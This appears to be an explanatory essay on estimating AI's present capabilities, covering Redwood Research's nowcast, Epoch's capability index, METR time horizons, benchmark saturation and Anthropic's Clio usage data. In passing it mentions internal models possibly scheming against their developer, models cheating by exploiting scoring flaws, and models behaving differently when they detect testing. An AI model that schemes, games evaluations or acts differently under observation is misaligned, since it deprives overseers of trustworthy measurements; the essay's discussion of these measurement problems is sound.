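# Measuring where AI stands now instead of forecasting where it will be

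## What nowcasting is and what it would mean for AI

Nowcasting means estimating the present or very recent state of something before complete data about it exist. The term began in meteorology, where it meant predicting the weather over the next few hours, and economists later borrowed it for estimating how fast an economy is growing in the current quarter. Nowcasting AI would mean estimating how capable AI systems are now, what people do with them, and how much harm they cause or threaten.

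The usual alternative is a timeline forecast, which predicts when AI will reach a stated level. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These forecasts disagree widely and can change within months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) recalled setting out to explain why people's expected dates for AGI kept getting later, then seeing the mood reverse as the research was ending. For example, in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) actually work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, Karpathy reported never having felt so far behind as a programmer. Karpathy had reassessed what AI could already do, without any clearer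 view of the 2030s. Given the disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, it is worth asking whether one can plan from what AI does today.

### Weather and the economy

The World Meteorological Organization defines weather nowcasts as reaching about two hours ahead, while other definitions allow up to six. A forecaster uses radar echoes, satellite images and station readings to identify individual storms, calculate each one's speed and direction, and estimate when it will arrive. Only the next few hours are uncertain, because instruments have already recorded current conditions, and forecasters can check the forecast against the actual weather the same day.

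Economists start from a worse position, because they have to estimate even the present and the recent past. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, takes time to calculate because statisticians assemble it from surveys, government records and company data. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an "advance" estimate of growth about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second estimate at 60 days and a third at 90. According to *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA, 2026), the most comprehensive sources, such as tax records, can take months or even years to become available. Survey responses also arrive slowly. An economist interviewed by Marketplace (2023) described a survey with a few thousand respondents in its first month and over 10,000 a month later.

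Central banks set interest rates before official growth figures arrive, so they nowcast. They once relied on rules of thumb and judgment and now mostly use statistical models. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a well-known American model and explains how it works on its *GDPNow* (2026) page. Nowcasting has three parts: a hidden quantity (the economy's true growth in the quarter), early indicators that tend to move with it, and a later official figure that shows how far off the estimate was.

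GDPNow splits GDP into 13 components. For each, a "bridge equation" ties the component to monthly data that bear on it. In its simplest form:

growth of the component = a + b × growth of the indicator + error

Economists estimate *a* and *b* from past quarters, for which BEA has already published the component. They put in the current quarter's numbers, such as retail sales for consumer spending or construction data for housing investment. If a month's data aren't out yet, they use a statistical projection. The nowcast is the sum of the 13 results, each weighted by its share of GDP. The Atlanta Fed repeats the calculation six or seven times a month and makes no adjustments by judgment. Once it has begun nowcasting a quarter, it doesn't change the code until BEA's advance estimate comes out, so nobody can adjust the model in response to incoming data.

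The official figure does two jobs in this arrangement. Past releases supply *a* and *b*, and the next release supplies the error.

### An official figure that keeps changing

The third quarter of 2026 is a good example, partly because it makes the official figure look less reliable. On September 17, with two weeks of the quarter left, GDPNow put growth at an annual rate of 5.1%. Chinn (2026), in *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters*, noted that this was well above other nowcasts. By October 27 the Atlanta Fed (2026) had lowered its estimate to an annual rate of 3.4%, which is about 0.8% growth in the quarter itself. The next day, on the eve of the official release, Horpedahl (2026), in *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?*, averaged GDPNow with the betting market Kalshi and expected a first official figure of about 3.2%, much the same as a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists.

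The official number followed on October 29, when BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4%, exactly matching GDPNow's estimate from two days earlier. On November 25, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because of upward revisions to investment and consumer spending. Compared with 4.3%, GDPNow's October 27 estimate was 0.9 percentage points too low, while its odd-looking 5.1% from September was slightly closer, at 0.8 points too high. That may well be luck, and GDPNow is designed to predict the advance estimate anyway. But judging a nowcast's accuracy still requires choosing which official figure to compare it with.

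A revision of 0.9 points is larger than usual. BEA reports that between 2000 and 2024 the estimate of growth changed by an average of 0.52 points from the advance to the third estimate. Later revisions change it more. BEA (2023) put the average change from the advance estimate to the latest available one at 1.2 points, although the early estimates got the direction of change right 95% of the time. Even the latest version is an estimate. BEA (2024) acknowledges that standard errors and other conventional measures cannot establish how accurate GDP is, so the agency instead assesses reliability by how much its estimates change as better data come in.

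Still, an imperfect official figure is enough to expose a bad nowcast. For the last quarter of 2025, all four sources that Horpedahl then tracked put growth well over 2%, and some put it above 3%. BEA first reported 1.4% and later cut that to 0.5%. The models had missed a drop in government spending, so their builders knew where to look for the error. Horpedahl has also scored five sources over 14 quarters against the most recent official data. Kalshi had the lowest average error. The St. Louis Fed's nowcast had the highest, though it came closest in five of the quarters. Averaging Kalshi with the *Wall Street Journal* survey gave a lower average error than any single source, at 0.68 percentage points.

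### AI has indicators but no official figure

There are many early indicators of AI progress. The most familiar is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers also combine many scores into a single number for each model, called a capability index, or measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, called a time horizon. Other indicators come from inside AI companies. Internal use is a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. AI-assisted AI research is the part of that work in which models help design, program and test their successors. It matters because it could make all the other indicators rise faster.

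No agency publishes an official figure, 30 days after each quarter, for how capable AI was or how much it sped up research. A nowcaster of AI therefore cannot fit *a* and *b* to past quarters or find out afterwards how far off the estimate was. Some nowcasts can be checked later, because a company's revenue eventually appears in its accounts and outsiders can test a model once the company releases it. But nowcasts of the quantities people care about most can seldom be scored, so a bad nowcaster can keep publishing estimates indefinitely.

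*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is the closest thing to such a nowcast. The post gives one researcher's best guesses about the start of April 2026, mostly without supporting argument. The author calls it "a scenario forecast, but for the present". One guess is that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. The author guesses that overall AI progress sped up much less, perhaps 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only one of the things it depends on.

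The 1.6 figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. The post suggests that engineers' current work might take 3 to 20 times longer without AI, but the smallest speed-up they would accept in exchange for giving up AI tools is about 1.6 times. The answers differ because people have moved toward tasks where AI helps a lot, including some of lower value. GDP has agreed accounting rules for questions like this, but AI speed-up does not, so two careful people could agree about everything that happened in the office and still differ several-fold about the size of the speed-up.

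Or take the post's estimate of AI's share of the US economy:

$100 billion in yearly revenue × 3 × 0.65 ÷ $31.4 trillion = 0.62%

The author rounds this to about 0.5%. The 3 is a guess at how far AI's effect on GDP exceeds the revenue, and the 0.65 is a guess at how much of that effect falls in the United States. We will eventually be able to check much of the revenue term against accounts, but no scheduled BEA release will let us check the 3. The author also suspects that some of the gain will never show up in GDP statistics because it is an improvement in quality.

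The guesses also soon became outdated. Redwood Research published them just before Anthropic announced Mythos, a more capable model, and the author's views shifted after the announcement. The post keeps the original numbers and links to the updates. GDPNow's estimate also changes when new retail data come out, but statistical agencies publish their release dates in advance, whereas an AI company decides what to announce and when.

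### Four quantities to keep apart

"How far along is AI?" can mean at least four things, and the Redwood Research post happens to contain a guess about each.

| Quantity | Guess for the start of April 2026 | What could later score it |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | On work that takes an AI company's engineer about 5 hours, Anthropic's best internal model does better about half the time | Outside tests, if the company releases the model |
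| What people use them for | General-purpose AI earns around $100 billion a year (a rough proxy for use) | Company accounts |
| What harm they cause | The rate of cybercrime is not elevated | Crime statistics, late and incomplete |
| How likely future harm is from systems that exist now | A 0.5% chance that the best internal systems are scheming, in a moderately coherent way, against their developer | Very little |

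The easiest of these to measure is not a reliable guide to the others, as the post's own guesses illustrate. Models did worse on ordinary engineering tasks from inside AI companies than on benchmarks and other work that is easy to check, so test scores overstate how useful the models are at work. People were finding software vulnerabilities at a much higher rate than usual, but cybercrime had not risen, so heavy use of a dangerous skill had not so far led to the corresponding harm.

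The harm seen so far is least informative about risk when disasters are rare. The author doubts that publicly released models had more than doubled the risk of bioterrorism, but is "pretty unsure". Bioterror attacks are so rare that even if the risk had doubled, years could pass without one, so a lack of attacks would not show whether the risk had increased.

The 0.5% estimate has the same problem. Suppose nobody ever finds evidence of scheming in those systems. Someone who had put the chance of scheming at 5% would have expected that outcome at least 95% of the time, and someone who had said 0.5% would have expected it at least 99.5% of the time. Their scores would be almost identical, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Risk is probably the most important quantity for planning, but experience corrects estimates of it the least.

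### Nowcasts, timeline forecasts and nearcasts

A nowcast concerns the present, and a timeline forecast concerns a future date. In weather and economics, where someone checks the results, the nowcast is often the safer bet. In AI the forecast can be safer because it can be easier to test. Alongside its guesses about the present, Redwood Research forecast a 60% chance that within six months the best AI, given $1 million of computing per target, could build a strong attack on one of the ten most important consumer software targets, such as the Chrome browser, without human help. Somebody with the money and a model without safety restrictions could have tested that. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether engineers in April worked as if they were 1.6 times as fast.

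A nowcast also can't serve as a forecast by itself. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it cannot do yet, so extrapolating from its present uses will badly underestimate what is coming. This is a good argument against using a nowcast as a forecast, but not against using it to describe the present. The argument matters for anyone whose plans take years to carry out, since those plans have to suit a later AI.

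A third method, nearcasting, has a confusingly similar name. *AI strategy nearcasting* (Karnofsky, 2022) proposes working through the strategic questions about transformative AI, meaning AI that dramatically speeds up science and technology, on the assumption that the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky compared this to the election site FiveThirtyEight's "Now-Cast" of who would win if the vote were held today. Karnofsky's own nearcast is about what an imaginary AI company, Magma, should do when it could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models largely through human feedback on many kinds of tasks, and it can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying a similar, less safe one in the meantime.

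This is a conditional exercise that estimates neither the present nor a date. It is appealing because people can think concretely about a company resembling those that exist, and repeat the exercise later to see whether the advice changes. Karnofsky does not expect the assumption to hold exactly, because a world that still looked ordinary a year before transformative AI would have to change extremely fast, which he thinks unlikely. The method also depends on a separate judgment of what AI can do today. In the 2022 scenario, AI cannot yet fully automate scientific and technological progress, which was easy to judge at the time. Anyone repeating the exercise now would first need a nowcast of how much AI research the models already carry out.

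## Capability tests and what happens when models reach the top scores

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence of what AI models can do. A raw score is hard to interpret because it depends on the test's difficulty as well as the model's ability. A model that gets 60% on high-school math may be weaker than one that gets 10% on research problems. Researchers therefore use statistics to separate ability from difficulty. Epoch AI infers a test's difficulty from the scores of many AI models, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it.

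### One number from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rests on this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit below it 27%, and a model two units above it 88%.

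Only the scores are known, so Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best. Say model A scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the hard test is three units harder. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so it is one unit more capable than A and would probably get about 95% on the easy test. This method lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests. Such cases are common because people rarely run old models on new benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index for its models.

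The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The scale therefore needs two points fixed by convention. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas an earlier version of the index had GPT-5 at 2.7. The index ranks GPT-5 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but calling it 15% more capable would be meaningless.

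### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure AI ability in a unit people already understand. They timed experts on a range of software and AI research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

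METR has kept the estimates going and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each AI it fits a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log₂ h as capability and log₂ t as difficulty. But because METR measures difficulty by the time people need, the result is in hours.

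METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. For the formula to give 80%, β multiplied by 2.45 must equal 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2), so β is about 0.57. Each doubling of task length then cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. The curve is symmetrical, so it also implies a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 12.5 hours.

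The same calculation gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that number is unreliable because it comes from the far end of a curve fitted mostly to longer tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabeled. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. This difficulty matters because whether AI is safe and whether it can replace workers often depend on what it can do almost every time.

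A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on every task. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer starting a contract, so an employee who already knows the project would often finish a "two-hour task" sooner.

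### Why a high score carries little information

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. It becomes less useful well before models reach 100%, and the logistic model can be used to calculate how much less.

Let p be a model's chance of success on a task. One attempt gives more information about the model's capability when p rises faster with capability and when luck affects the result less. In the logistic model, the rate at which p rises with capability is proportional to p(1 − p), and the variance due to luck is p(1 − p). The information is the square of that rate divided by the variance, so it is also proportional to p(1 − p).

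| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

A task that a model solves 99% of the time gives about 25 times less information about the model's capability than one it solves half the time, so with the same number of tasks, the margin of error is five times as wide. On a 100-task benchmark, a model that improves from 50% to 67% solves 17 more tasks. The same improvement in capability starting from 99% raises the score to 99.5%, a gain of half a task, which one ambiguous question would hide.

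The same applies at the bottom of the scale, because a 1% success rate is as uninformative as a 99% one. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched it in March, people could solve every environment but the best AI models scored under 1%, so the test could show only that models were bad at it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The test was most useful for measuring progress in the months between those results. However, the 100% score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, a level at which the test can still separate models well.

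Models are taking somewhat longer to reach the top scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score was 8% when the paper came out in early 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

METR's task suite had the same problem. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The margins of error shrank, but they grew again within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities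 (again)* (2026). The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had estimated, not measured, how long humans take.

The interval extends much further up than down. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

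The analyst's choices matter more when models are near the top of the task range. METR found and fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. A model in the middle of the range has plenty of successes and failures to determine its curve, but near the top the penalty has more influence on the curve.

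METR reached the limit of the suite in May, when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That estimate still helps someone who wants to know whether AI can do a day's programming, but it can't be used to judge whether the next model is better.

Other researchers have had the same problem with much shorter tasks. *Think Fast* is a suite of 37 benchmarks that test what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated 4, and that the S-shaped curve no longer fitted as well.

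Noisy estimates can still give a person good reason to change their mind, as Cotra's forecast shows. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March, this forecast looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, yet even the bottom of its interval was slightly above the best estimate for Opus 4.5, which was about five hours.

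### METR's update of November 2026

METR replaced its saturated measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended work.

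On the new tasks, the best models score well beyond the old 16-hour limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold per year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time from the 2025 paper.

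A rough check gives a similar doubling time. Going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes between five and six doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.6 months. The two figures come from different task suites, so the close match may be partly luck, but only a large error in either one would bring the doubling time back to seven months.

The human times are a weaker part of the estimate. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and good estimates become harder to get as tasks get longer, because getting several people to do the same week-long task is expensive and some of them will give up or fail. For most of the older suite, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to try each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow person does not dominate. Where METR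 lacked reliable times, it used experts' estimates or the times from quality checks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR's original analysis treated each time as exactly known and ignored failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

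If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have assigned stronger experts to harder tasks, a possibility the public data can't rule out. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and AI is improving faster than the chart shows.

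The pace of improvement is therefore better established than the level, which is a problem for a nowcast because its purpose is to estimate the level. The size of the problem depends on how fast AI is improving. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, and the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months.

Models did less impressively on METR's open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests for AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two accounts of the test-design results that are hard to reconcile. It reports that METR staff found none of the AI's designs useful, but it also quotes METR's rating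 of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The rating is probably the better guide because it is in METR's own words. It suggests that models improved from a low base but that researchers still could not rely on them for this work.

These tasks matter more for a nowcast of AI research than their small number suggests. Much of AI research is designing good experiments and choosing research directions, and nobody can score either automatically. These tasks are also the hardest to turn into a trend, because a few researchers judging whether work meets a standard produce a ranking with only a few levels, and there is no obvious way to place those levels on METR's curve. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests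 and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

METR's early work had already found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are many times shorter than extrapolated benchmark horizons.

### Contamination and test setup

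A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the answers. Benchmark questions and discussions of them get onto the internet, and AI companies train their models on text from the internet. This is called contamination, and it raises the score without making the model better at solving new problems.

A milder version is possible even when the tasks are secret. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company that trained its models on similar problems could have raised their measured horizons, perhaps without intending to. With 14 tasks, two extra successes raise the success rate in that range by 14 percentage points. In reply to the post, one reader agreed that individual measurements were noisy and easy to game, but argued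 that the overall trend rested on six years of results and on similar trends in other data. This seems right about the trend, but the estimate for the newest model is again the least secure.

The result also depends on the software around the model. A model cannot edit files or run code without a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes any failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate set, about 1,000 runs, up to a limit on time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Afterwards it checks whether the limit was too tight and whether the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

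Each of those choices can change the result. More tokens give a model more chances to find and fix its mistakes, but they also cost more. A low score could mean that the model can't do the task, or that nobody paid for enough attempts. Testers therefore tend to underestimate what a determined user could get out of a model, unless contamination or cheating inflates the score. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which is a bigger worry in tests for dangerous behavior.

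On ARC-AGI-3, which model ranks first depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup, which puts it first by best published score. The standard setup is fairer for comparing the two models, but the adapted one is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because real users can adapt the setup too. A nowcast of risk should probably use the higher score.

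### Whether capability has a unit

A more basic objection to all these numbers is that nobody knows what one unit of capability is, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another or whether progress is speeding up.

The two Claude models mentioned earlier have horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. In hours, the newer model's gain of 7 is more than all earlier AI progress combined, but it amounts to only one and a quarter doublings, while going from one minute to five hours takes about eight. Whether the newer model looks like a historic leap or a fairly ordinary step therefore depends on the scale. Plotting METR's hours on a logarithmic scale also removes much of the contrast people often draw between METR's steep chart and the ECI's steady line.

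METR uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task, assuming that each doubling makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks without that assumption. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range before 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably required less improvement than METR's chart implies. The assumption holds up better for more recent doublings.

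The ECI avoids errors in human completion times because it doesn't use them, but its spacing depends on the logistic function, under which a rise from 27% to 50% counts the same as one from 50% to 73%. Epoch AI chose this function because it is standard in testing. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The choice of benchmarks also depends on the models, since people design tests that current models find hard but not impossible, and stop using them once every model does well. If new tests covered a wider or narrower range of difficulty than old ones, and the formula captured this badly, the index could show a change of pace that came more from test design than from changes in AI.

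Defenders of a shared index can concede most of this and still use it to combine dozens of inconsistent benchmarks into one ranking, because stretching or squeezing the scale unevenly never changes the order of the models. A ranking is enough for many purposes. A company choosing a model, or a government deciding which ones to test first, needs to know which are strongest but doesn't need the exact distances between them. However, the ranking averages whichever abilities the benchmarks cover, and a model that leads in programming may trail in something else.

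Claims about changes of pace are harder to defend, because an uneven scale can make steady progress look like acceleration. The best evidence here is Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, which used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several math benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test. For each measure, Epoch tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To avoid favoring curves that were merely flexible enough to fit past data, it fitted each one to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

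On three of the four measures, progress sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

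A scale with smoothly varying spacing could make steady progress look like acceleration, but it could not produce a sudden jump when companies introduced a new kind of model. This favors a real change, but the evidence is limited because on each measure several smooth, upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The agreement between the three measures that sped up is also weaker evidence than it looks, since all three consist largely of programming and math and could share the same distortion.

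Even if the acceleration on those three measures is real, it might be narrow. Companies can check answers in math and programming automatically, so they can train models in these subjects by trial and error at enormous scale. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked automatically. METR's test-design and philosophy tasks are examples of such work.

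## Data on how people use released models

Usage data cover whatever people bring to AI, including much of the open-ended work missing from benchmarks, which are limited to tasks that researchers thought of and knew how to score. AI companies hold most of these data because requests to their models pass through their systems. They can see the conversation, the time, the country, the model and the type of account, but usually not what the user did with the answer or whether it turned out to be right.

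### How Clio works

Companies handle far too many conversations for people to read, and many are private, so Anthropic has a model read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool it uses, also called Clio. Claude first answers set questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar. Claude writes a title and summary for each group and sorts the groups into broader categories. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model finally removes descriptions that still contain private information. Researchers see only the remaining categories and their sizes.

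Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and the results can be detailed enough to show changes from one day to the next. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports based on such data, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

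The privacy rules also remove rare uses. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) kept a group of similar requests only if it contained at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

### Success on longer tasks

The January edition used a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and a million records from its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. All came from one week in November 2025. Claude matched each to a task in O*NET, a US database of what workers in each occupation do. It also rated each on five new measures, which Anthropic calls "primitives": the task's complexity, the skills involved, its purpose (work, coursework or personal), how much Claude decided for itself, and whether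 Claude succeeded. The complexity measure includes an estimate of how long a person would need without AI, so readers can compare the data with METR's time horizons.

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is for work | 46% | 74% |
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Share rated successful | 67% | 49% |
| Human time at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

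On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more. It crossed 50% at 3.5 hours, which is between METR's time horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 2 hours) and Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours). Sonnet 4.5 was the main model in the sample, which was collected before Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

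This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because success falls so slowly with task length that a small rating error moves the crossing point a lot. On the API, success drops by roughly 3 percentage points per extra hour, so if Claude rated its work 5 points too generously, the true crossing point would be under 2 hours instead of 3.5. Success falls even more slowly on Claude.ai, so the 19-hour figure is more sensitive to rating errors.

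The API and Claude.ai data also measure different things. An API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. On Claude.ai, a user can spot a mistake, explain the request again and break a long job into steps. The 19-hour figure therefore describes what a person and a model can do together, while METR's horizon is for a model working without that help.

### Users choose the tasks

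METR gives every model the same tasks, but Claude's users choose what to ask for. Suppose Claude could do 30 of 100 ten-hour tasks, and users recognize half of the 70 it can't do and don't submit them. Claude then succeeds on 30 of the 65 tasks it receives, or 46%, compared with 30% if it had received all 100. Anthropic warns that success rates in its data will overstate capability if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail.

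People also use AI for difficult work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 500 participants each did four tasks and could use AI on any of them. Around 21% never used it and 17.5% always did. Among the rest, more people favored AI for the harder versions of tasks than for the easier ones. Users may also bring harder problems when a better model comes out, which would keep the success rate flat while capability rose. It is therefore difficult to tell whether success rates in usage data overstate or understate capability.

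The mix of users changes too. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released two stronger models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the average task on Claude.ai became slightly simpler. In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) put the average US wage for the work involved at $47.90 an hour, down from $49.30, and the education needed to understand a request at 11.9 years, down from 12.2. New users were asking about sports results and home maintenance, while programmers were moving to Claude Code, a separate product for writing software. Someone who looked only at the averages might have thought AI was becoming less useful for difficult work.

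People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had success rates about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was 3 points among people doing the same narrow type of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for model, country and purpose. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it, and the data don't include people who left.

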